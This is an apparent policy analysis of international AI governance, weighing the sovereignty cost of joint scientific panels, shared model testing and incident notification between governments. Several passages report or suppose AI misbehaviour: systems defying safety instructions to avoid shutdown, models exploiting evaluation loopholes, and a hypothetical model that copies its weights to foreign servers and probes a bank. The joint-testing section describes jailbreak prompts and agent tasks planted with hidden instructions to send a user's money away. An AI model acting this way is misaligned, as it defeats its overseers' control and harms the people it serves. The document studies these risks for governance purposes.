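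Letting the panel revise the threshold could raise the sovereignty cost considerably. If the panel only recommends a new threshold and governments decide whether to adopt it, its role remains close to scientific assessment. If the new threshold takes effect automatically, a group of scientists decides which developers a binding treaty covers. The proposal does not specify which it means, and governments would want to know before signing.

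Stauffacher argues that the core would hardly constrain anyone, because no country's development depends on outcomes that would endanger every country. This argument is more persuasive about the aim than about the means. Nobody wants to lose control of an AI system, but a government may well want to run a training project that its rivals consider too risky, and it may believe they are wrong. It would give up some authority by accepting their limit, even if the limit affected few projects.

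Bradley and Kelley expect a broad delegation to have a higher sovereignty cost than a narrow one, other things being equal. They also expect the cost to be particularly high for delegations on security, because these concern the preservation of the state. Stauffacher's core is narrow, which should lower its sovereignty cost, but it mostly covers security, which should raise it.

### Why extreme risks call for costly functions

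The core's sovereignty cost also depends on how anyone would check it, which Stauffacher does not specify. As a legal promise with no monitoring body and no access for outsiders, it would score (2, 0, 0), a lower sovereignty cost than any of the four functions in the table that involve a legal duty. If inspectors verified the promise by visiting data centres, the score would rise to (2, 2, 2), or to (2, 2, 3) if they had to examine weights.

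Shared test methods need no such checks because nobody gains by cheating. But a government that secretly broke a limit on dangerous training might gain a decisive lead, and each side would know that the other was tempted. Delegating monitoring makes promises to keep such a limit more credible, which is why Bradley and Kelley see it as useful where states have reasons to evade their commitments. The arrangements that would reassure a rival are therefore mostly in the lower half of the scoring table, where the sovereignty costs are highest.

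Existing proposals follow this pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several, including Belfield's plan for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "Global Compute Pause Button" by Ramiah and colleagues, with licences, chip registries and caps on training. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty whose members would verify one another's compliance. All of these depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. If engineers can make such tools reliable, a state might prove its compliance while showing outsiders less, which could lower the access score for compute inspection from 2 to 1, although the legal duty and the inspecting body would remain.

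Functions that require governments to give up little sovereignty can still reduce extreme risks. A scientific panel may identify a danger early, an incident alert may stop an accident from spreading, and a joint test may reveal that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But each government still decides for itself whether to act on what it learns. Information alone is most likely to be enough when a government is worried about its own developers, and least likely when it expects that slowing them down would make it lose a race.

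Stauffacher's main proposal for winning over reluctant states is to offer them technology. Countries that accept the binding core would get help adapting open models, shared regional computing facilities and funding for models that anyone can use. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on nuclear weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher concedes that many countries in the Global South think the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain, and insists that this time the help must come early and be funded.

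Such a bargain might win over most countries, but they would give up the least. Bradley and Kelley note that Iran and the Dominican Republic formally accept identical limits when they delegate authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Dominican Republic has neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, so it gives up very little. The United States and China would bear most of the sovereignty cost of the AI core and would probably also have to supply much of the technology. In return, each would get a limit on the other. Stauffacher relies on this mutual limit, since obligations defined by capability would apply equally to American and Chinese models. But each country would have to believe that the other was keeping to the limit, and without better technical tools that probably means letting inspectors in.

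## Joint scientific assessment of AI risk

Scientific assessment has one of the lowest scores in the table, with 1 for delegation and 0 for both obligation and access. But some panel designs require governments to give up more sovereignty than others.

### Who writes and who approves

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how it works in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A plenary of all the member governments decides the rules of procedure.

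Approval lowers the sovereignty cost because a government can block a sentence it dislikes. It also raises that cost, because a government cannot easily dispute a finding it has approved, which makes approving the summary a little like making a political promise. A panel that publishes on its own authority gives governments no veto but leaves them free to disagree. Approval is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and Oweke reports that the approval stage has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI report on that schedule would describe models that were no longer in use.

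The choice of experts has less effect on the sovereignty cost. If a common body picks them, a government may receive a report by people it would have rejected, but the report cannot change its laws. The same is largely true of recommendations, because governments can resist the pressure to follow a panel's advice. The cost becomes serious only if they agree beforehand to follow the advice or to let the panel's findings take effect automatically, as would happen under one reading of Stauffacher's threshold proposal.

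The score depends most on what evidence the panel may use. A panel that reads only published research needs no special access. If it could demand companies' internal test results, the companies' home governments would have to legally require them to hand those results over, and the function would score (2, 1, 1), the same as declaring chips to an international body.

### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs. Their remit excludes military uses of AI. The resolution does not oblige companies or governments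 to give them information.

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed this channel. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. AP (2026) reported more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the United States and China have two each. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its members work mainly for American ones.

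The resolution did not set the panel's working methods, so its members had to devise them. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, described these methods to the General Assembly in June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). At the end of drafting, members could not veto the text, but any member could refuse to sign off and have the disagreement stated in the report, which nobody did. Ressa warned that consensus among 40 people makes a text more moderate, and told governments to treat the findings as a minimum statement of the panel's concerns.

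The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. In one study it cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also describes benefits, such as the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, which more than three million researchers now use. Where studies conflict, the panel reports both sides. For example, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect.

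The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told the General Assembly that advising on policy was not the panel's role and would quickly politicise it. Tanner and colleagues describe this as a deliberate decision by the co-chairs, though they had little choice because the resolution used the word "non-prescriptive". At the June meeting, the main bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and China wanted practical ones. India, a member of the same bloc, warned the panel against prescribing policy.

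Evidence is hard to separate from advice. For example, the panel writes that national and regional AI safety institutes may help governments build expertise. A government could read that as a suggestion, but it has no duty to respond.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a similar assessment produced outside the UN. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio also chairs this report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, and the writing team has full control over the content.

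The EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China, nominated advisers to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nominating an adviser did not mean endorsing the findings. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. It also makes no specific policy recommendations. The United States is not among the 29 countries. The US Department of Commerce had been named on the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that the American government commented on drafts of the second and then declined to sign the final version.

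| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | They appoint the leadership | They vote on the Secretary-General's list | They nominate advisers |
| Governments' part in the text | They review drafts and approve the summary | None | Their nominees comment on drafts |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |

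The second edition is narrower than the UN panel's report, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. One of its main findings is that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until the model is in use.

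The UN panel reached much the same conclusion about testing, but the two assessments are not independent. They share a chair and at least two other experts, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the earlier report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The overlap makes governments less likely to receive contradictory advice, but if the first group misjudged a risk, the second could easily repeat the mistake.

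### Why the United States voted no

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States had requested the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in opposing the list. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian member.

If delegating this function gives up almost no sovereignty, the American vote needs explaining, especially as the US representative said the objection was made "with sovereignty in mind". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speech, and AP quotes more of it. The reasons fall into three groups.

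Some of the US objections concern the forum. The representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said that the Trump administration would support cooperation on AI among "like-minded nations". Other objections concern what the panel might lead to. The United States said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle the technology. The administration also objected to the panel's design, saying that its members were not selected transparently.

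None of these reasons is an objection to scientists summarising research. The United States also could not have ceded authority over AI to the panel, which cannot regulate, inspect or demand anything, and whose members make no decisions on behalf of governments.

The history of the resolution supports this reading. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, under the same US administration. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports no American objection to it. The United States was willing to object alone at that meeting, where it demanded a vote on a different resolution and was the only country to oppose it. By February, American diplomats had seen the list of the scientific panel's members, and they objected to the panel "as currently constituted". The administration's general view of the UN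 may also have hardened in between, so the membership is only a possible explanation.

The United States declined to back the safety report in the same month, even though the report has no UN mandate, is run with the help of a close American ally, and cannot regulate anything. A dislike of the UN therefore cannot explain the decision. The administration gave no public reason. It may have disagreed with the content, or it may have been avoiding international commitments of all kinds, as it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. But American officials did comment on the drafts, which suggests that they had no objection in principle to joint assessment. They also attended the Geneva dialogue in July, where the panel presented its report. Tanner and colleagues note that a White House adviser spoke there in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

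The concern about what a joint assessment might lead to has some basis. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in 2027, will hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Many developing countries have said they want the process to lead to comprehensive international frameworks. Guterres called for a global system of AI governance when he opened the Geneva meeting, and in November asked governments to develop a framework within a year. In climate policy, the IPCC published its first report two years before governments agreed on the UN climate convention.

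Still, the United States would lose authority only if it later agreed to such a framework. Until then, a scientific report can make refusal more embarrassing, which probably matters politically to some governments, but it does not reduce what they are entitled to decide.

The claim that states give up almost no sovereignty by delegating this function therefore holds for the UN's version of it. Losing the vote meant only that the United States couldn't stop other countries from asking 40 scientists for a report. It doesn't have to answer the panel's questions or act on its findings. There is no treaty, and the resolution only encourages states to contribute money. Other governments saw no conflict between the panel and their sovereignty. At the June meeting, the Arab Group insisted on each state's sovereign right to make its own AI policy and welcomed the panel in the same speech.

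### Working without the companies' data

States give up little sovereignty to the panel, which limits what it can find out. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they make many decisions about safeguards and release internally. Some developers now hold back models above a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and nobody outside verifies it.

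Both assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The safety report, for example, describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The scientists could report this because the companies had disclosed it. If another developer had found the same problem and kept quiet, neither assessment would have mentioned it. Including technology company employees on the panel does not solve this, since they presumably cannot publish their employers' secrets.

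Published research also lags behind AI deployment. Bengio told the General Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies release the technology at scale without waiting for them. A panel that relies on such studies will struggle to warn governments about a particular new model. It is better suited to questions that stay open for years, such as how AI affects employment or whether a type of safeguard works. The thematic briefs may shorten the delay, but they still depend on published evidence.

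Governments without their own experts have the most to gain from joint assessment. Uganda's delegate said in June that developing countries lack even the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems, and Morocco's delegate complained that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that build it. The panel can tell these governments which company claims other researchers support, but for the newest models it often has to start from the same company documents.

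The United States and China learn less from such a report, because they have their own specialists and most of the leading developers. They could still gain an account of the risks that scientists from both countries have agreed on. If the two governments ever negotiated a limit on dangerous training, neither could then easily dismiss the danger as the other's invention. But the panel's American and Chinese members speak only for themselves, so their agreement commits neither government.

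Companies could give the panel more evidence voluntarily, which would raise its access score to 1 without creating any obligation. But they would choose what to show, and would have little reason to include their worst results. A legal duty to disclose would be more useful, but it would fall mainly on companies in the United States and China, so the panel would need the cooperation of a government that voted against its appointment.

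## Shared evaluation methods and joint testing

A government that wants its own evidence about a model has to test the model or rely on someone else's test. The scoring table covered two ways to cooperate on testing: sharing test methods, scored (0, 0, 0), and joint testing, scored (1, 0, 2). Governments could also cooperate more closely than either option allows.

### From published methods to a common tester

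| Form of cooperation | What each government still decides |
|---|---|
| Publishing test methods | Everything |
| Running the same test separately | Whether to follow the procedure, and what its own results mean |
| Testing one model together | What the shared results mean, and whether to test again |
| Accepting another state's results | How to respond to results it did not produce |
| Leaving the test to an international body | At most, how to respond |

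A government can publish its evaluation methods without committing itself to anything. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, released a draft guide to automated tests of language models and asked for public comment. Any other government could use the guide, ignore it or improve on it.

A state first gives up a decision when it promises to accept another state's results. If Japan agreed that a model which passed a British hacking test needs no Japanese one, it could no longer require its own test before the model goes on sale, even if its experts thought the British test was too easy.

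Countries can also promise only to accept each other's test results. Under a 1981 OECD decision, members accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed guidelines, but each government still judges whether the chemical is safe enough. In an AI version, Japan would accept Britain's score for a model and decide for itself what score was good enough.

The table orders these arrangements by the decisions they take away from governments, which is only part of their sovereignty cost. The developer's home state gives up the most in joint testing, because foreign officials get to use the model, while the countries where the company sells the model give up the most under a duty to accept another government's test results. The United States might prefer that other governments accept American results, and a country with no frontier developer might prefer to take part in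 the testing. The scoring rule cannot rank the two arrangements, because joint testing involves more access and a duty to accept results involves more delegation.

### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a mandate centred on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, as well as the network's present name, which no longer mentions safety.

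The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States involved. On 13 February 2026, a day after the United States voted against the UN panel's members, NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST said the consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The US government evidently had no general objection to technical cooperation on AI, at least in a small group whose work it could shape.

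UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several principles the members agree on. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members had not agreed on how much information evaluators should share.

Their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is narrower than these principles and covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a model was safe to release.

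### The joint exercises

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's part in the network's joint exercises and found three published exercises, the last from July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the November 2024 pilot, which included results in Swahili and Yoruba.

The February 2025 exercise included a multilingual part that tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Nine institutes took part, not including the American one (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Many of the prompts were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright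 violations. Others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another model graded the answers, and human annotators checked the grades.

The annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, though always within about 10–15%. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. The models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, which surprised the institutes.

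In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. In the part on fraud and leaks, each agent had 156 tasks per language and simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Seah and colleagues report that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one passed about 23% (14% to 35%).

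These rates are far lower than in February, but they do not show that agents were dangerous in more than half of the tasks, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

In the cybersecurity part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two public hacking benchmarks on two open models. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task, and then varied them to see what changed.

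Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Some institutes have worked in pairs instead, as the British and American ones did on Kimi K3 in 2026. After the July 2025 exercise, South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work such as customer service. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes that test. Tests by pairs are easier to organise, but their results don't show whether ten governments could agree on a finding.

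The exercises are also weak evidence that states would give each other access to unreleased models. All but one of the main models tested in 2025 had published weights, so anyone could have downloaded them without a government's permission.

### Whether one state can rely on another's test

A government that accepts a foreign result needs to know that it would have got roughly the same result itself. The exercises revealed several reasons why its own result might differ.

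Test settings can change a model's score, though their effect varies. Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made one model in the cybersecurity tests less accurate but barely affected the other. South Korea varied the temperature for the larger model in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra hacking successes. Governments can avoid most of this variation by agreeing on the settings in advance. When Singapore repeated some of the February tests under fixed settings, the results were consistent enough that the institutes analysed a single run.

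Errors in the test environment are harder to notice. The agents ran into software bugs in 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. A government that relied on such a test could underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

Grading caused larger differences. In February the grading model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In July the disagreement was greater, at 15–36% for one grading model and 23–41% for the other, depending on language. Both were usually more lenient than people. In one task an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the grading models classified the request as harmless.

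The network advises evaluators to check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. This would help, but human annotators also disagreed with each other. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some avoided giving a pass or fail in doubtful cases, while others always gave one.

Translation added more errors. In the July exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed, which could make the tool fail. Institutes could correct such mistakes with enough checking, but even a correctly translated prompt can have a different right answer in another country. One February prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian institute, which assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, pointed out that the poem's copyright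 had expired in Canada in 2016. A request that counts as a violation in one country may therefore be lawful in another, and better methods would not make the two governments grade it the same way.

The tests were also small. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 54%, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones. If a treaty set the pass mark at 50%, this test could not show whether the model's true pass rate was above or below it. Large differences are more reliable. The larger model in the July exercise did better than the smaller one in all nine languages, and a government could reasonably accept that finding without repeating the test.

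The evidence therefore supports accepting another state's test data more than its judgement of whether a model is too risky. A foreign institute can report that a model completed a certain share of hacking tasks under stated conditions, but whether that share is too high depends on each country's laws, defences and tolerance for risk.

### Institutes without their own tests or powers

Some governments would depend on foreign tests even without a promise to accept them. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power and access to models. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

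The same is true of Canada, so a lack of money does not fully explain it. Neither country's role shows whether it wanted to do more. Adan and colleagues still see a risk that taking part will leave weaker institutes dependent on stronger ones, and they recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the exercise to lead. The grading problems in July support their concern, because the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya could judge the Kiswahili answers but did not control the grading system.

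Such a country would lose a legal choice that it can hardly use at present by promising to accept foreign results. But the promise would restrict the country more if it later built its own testing capacity and disagreed with the results.

Many governments also have little authority to act on a test, whoever runs it. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Four in five of the bodies responsible for them had mandates older than general-purpose AI. An institute that cannot delay a release gives up almost nothing by accepting a foreign test result, and the result does little to protect its citizens. If its parliament later gave it the power to block releases, a promise to accept foreign results would have a real sovereignty cost.

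### Tests that contain secrets

The tests most relevant to extreme risks are the hardest to share. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs difficult questions and correct answers. A foreign official who reads them may learn what the government sharing them knows about such weapons and which steps its experts consider hardest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses Canada's institute, warns that some test datasets contain detailed information on making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

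Test results can be sensitive too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that leaked results could point rivals towards promising research, and that leaked techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it. Companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that passed their secrets to other governments.

The usual reply is that governments can share information in tiers. Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes share testing standards, testing software and definitions of incidents with the whole network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and, once a model is public, the results of its pre-release tests. They would not normally share test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, or model weights, though they might share some of these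 with a close ally. The Logic reported that Britain and the United States already had an agreement to share information and develop tests together.

ISED proposes a similar division by audience. The public would learn how evaluators built and checked a dangerous dataset without seeing its contents. Trusted governments could receive more under suitable controls, and developers would get the details they need to fix their models. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, also reserves specific weaknesses in a model for private disclosure.

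Tiers address the objection to sharing methods. They also keep the sovereignty cost low, because each government decides what goes in each tier. They help less when a government is asked to accept a result, because it cannot fully check a test whose questions it has not seen. The network's 2025 exercises largely avoided this problem by using public benchmarks, even for hacking, so they did not show whether members would trust each other's secret tests.

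Secrecy also has a scientific purpose, because models can memorise published answers. ISED therefore recommends withholding a large part of each test set, and suggests that impartial outside bodies, including the network's members, hold the questions. An international body could hold the questions for ordinary tests without much difficulty, but for weapons tests governments would have to give it the information they most want to protect.

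### Testing practice between the United States and China

On 10 November 2026, a week before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would be part of a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, alongside a channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

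Bessent proposed that the two countries share methods, not that either test the other's models or accept its results, so both governments would remain free to choose their own tests and draw their own conclusions. The United States would still have to decide how much to reveal. When the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, it did not disclose the document or the metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. American officials might have to choose between telling China more than they had told the public and offering only general principles.

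China has also proposed pooling evaluation work more widely. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Tanner and colleagues report that it called on organisations worldwide to combine their testing capabilities and benchmarks. A state can pool benchmarks without giving up any authority. But because China is outside the institutes' network, its initiative could produce a separate set of tests.

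Common methods would make it easier for the two governments to compare their findings. If both measured hacking ability on the same tasks with the same settings, an American official would know what a Chinese score meant. The official would still have to trust that China had tested its strongest model and reported the score honestly. To check, the United States would need access to the model and, for some tests, its weights.

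## Notification of serious AI incidents

Incident notification means that one government warns others when an AI system has done serious harm or come close to it. The receiving government does not need to use the model or visit the company, so a promise to send alerts scored only (1, 0, 1) in the table. But the function ranges from a phone call between two officials to a legal duty with a deadline, and some versions have a much higher sovereignty cost.

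### Five choices behind an alert

Governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and existing rules differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, such as an injury or a disruption of critical infrastructure, and classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard. California's Senate Bill 53 counts the unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should report serious security breaches, including those in which a model copies its own weights, even if nobody is injured. A wider definition gives earlier warning but requires governments to report more events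 that embarrass their companies.

If the home government decides whether an event meets the definition, it can call a serious event minor. It loses that discretion if an international body can overrule it.

The agreement also needs a deadline and a rule for when it begins to run. A government that has one hour to report must do so before it understands what happened, but a month gives it time to work out a favorable account. If the period begins only when the government has finished its own assessment, the government can delay its report by prolonging the assessment, even if the deadline is short.

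How much a government will put in the alert depends on who receives it. It might tell a single ally almost everything. It would tell a rival less, and it would have to assume that anything it sent to fifty governments would leak.

Finally, the agreement has to specify what the recipient may do after receiving an alert. It might only file the alert, or it might have the right to ask questions, warn other countries or send investigators. This choice can raise the sovereignty cost the most, because it can give outsiders the power to act on what they are told.

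### One escape under three arrangements

Suppose that engineers at an American company discover that a model they were testing has copied its weights to rented servers in Brazil. They shut down the original, but they cannot tell whether the copy is running or has moved to other servers. A few hours later, the Brazilian servers start probing the network of a Chinese bank.

With a hotline, an American official could call Beijing that night and explain that the traffic comes from a runaway program, not an American attack. Chinese officials could warn the bank and ask what to look for. But the American government would choose whether to call and which questions to answer. If it preferred to hunt for the copy in secret over the weekend, China could at most complain about a broken promise.

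With a common report format, the company or its government would fill in a form giving the date, the type of system, the cause and the harm. They would do this some weeks later, too late to help the bank on Friday night, but if several companies had reported similar escapes, an analyst might notice that they had all made the same mistake in isolating their test networks.

A binding duty to notify an international body within 24 hours would require the United States to report by Saturday night, even if it preferred to wait. The body could then warn Brazil, which a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not include. The US government would also need the legal power to make the company report to it first, because otherwise it might not know about the incident.

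| Choice | Hotline | Common report format | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Whatever the caller considers serious | Events that fit a shared definition | Events that meet a test in the agreement |
| Who decides | The caller | Whoever files the report | The home government, applying the test |
| How fast | At once, if at all | Weeks or months | 24 hours |
| Who receives it | One other government | A shared database | An international body, then its members |
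| What the recipient may do | Ask questions | Compare cases | Demand a reply and warn others |
| Obligation, delegation, access | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) if voluntary | (2, 1, 1) |

The binding duty has the same score as declaring chips to an international body. If the body could also send a team to examine the company's computers, the score would rise to (2, 2, 2), the same as on-site compute inspection. The hotline and the format together would still score only (1, 0, 1). They would complement each other, since the hotline helps during an emergency and the format helps people learn from it.

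### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up something close to a hotline for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covers it in one sentence of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The two versions therefore probably mean the same thing, but the wording would matter if American officials later argued that an accident with a less advanced system did not qualify.

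On a strict reading, both governments promised to create a channel but did not promise to use it, which is a weaker obligation than the promise of alerts in the scoring table. Treasury Secretary Bessent went further in November, saying that either government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But if criminals altered a Chinese model with published weights and used it to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would be expected to send an alert or would even know about the attack.

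The low sovereignty cost of an alert system, which does not slow down any developer, probably made agreement easier. The Straits Times reported that Trump accepted the channel at the same meeting where he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

The two governments left most of the five choices for later. Chinese officials involved in the talks said that time had been very short and that the countries planned to take up specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article lists what they still had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The last item would make the channel more than a hotline, because penalizing a government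 for not reporting makes sense only if it is obliged to report. But the list comes from a media account and may not reflect China's negotiating position.

EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria and an agreed way to respond, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In the example of the Chinese bank, a call from Washington would help only if the official in Beijing believed it. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even those.

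Staffing damaged the previous attempt. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the United States had staffed it.

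The new dialogue began among trade officials. In September, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries discussed AI for the first time under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). An official from a finance or trade ministry may have good access to the leadership but would need help from intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to judge an urgent alert. Separately, the two militaries are working on a memorandum about crisis communication. An escaped model that attacked a military network could fall under both arrangements, so officials would have to decide which channel to use.

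A well-staffed line still fails if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, and China declined the call. A promise to answer would therefore be nearly as useful as a promise to alert, but neither government's September text contains a promise to answer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next AI dialogue as scheduled for November. By early December, no known public record showed whether the dialogue had taken place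 as planned or what it had settled. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

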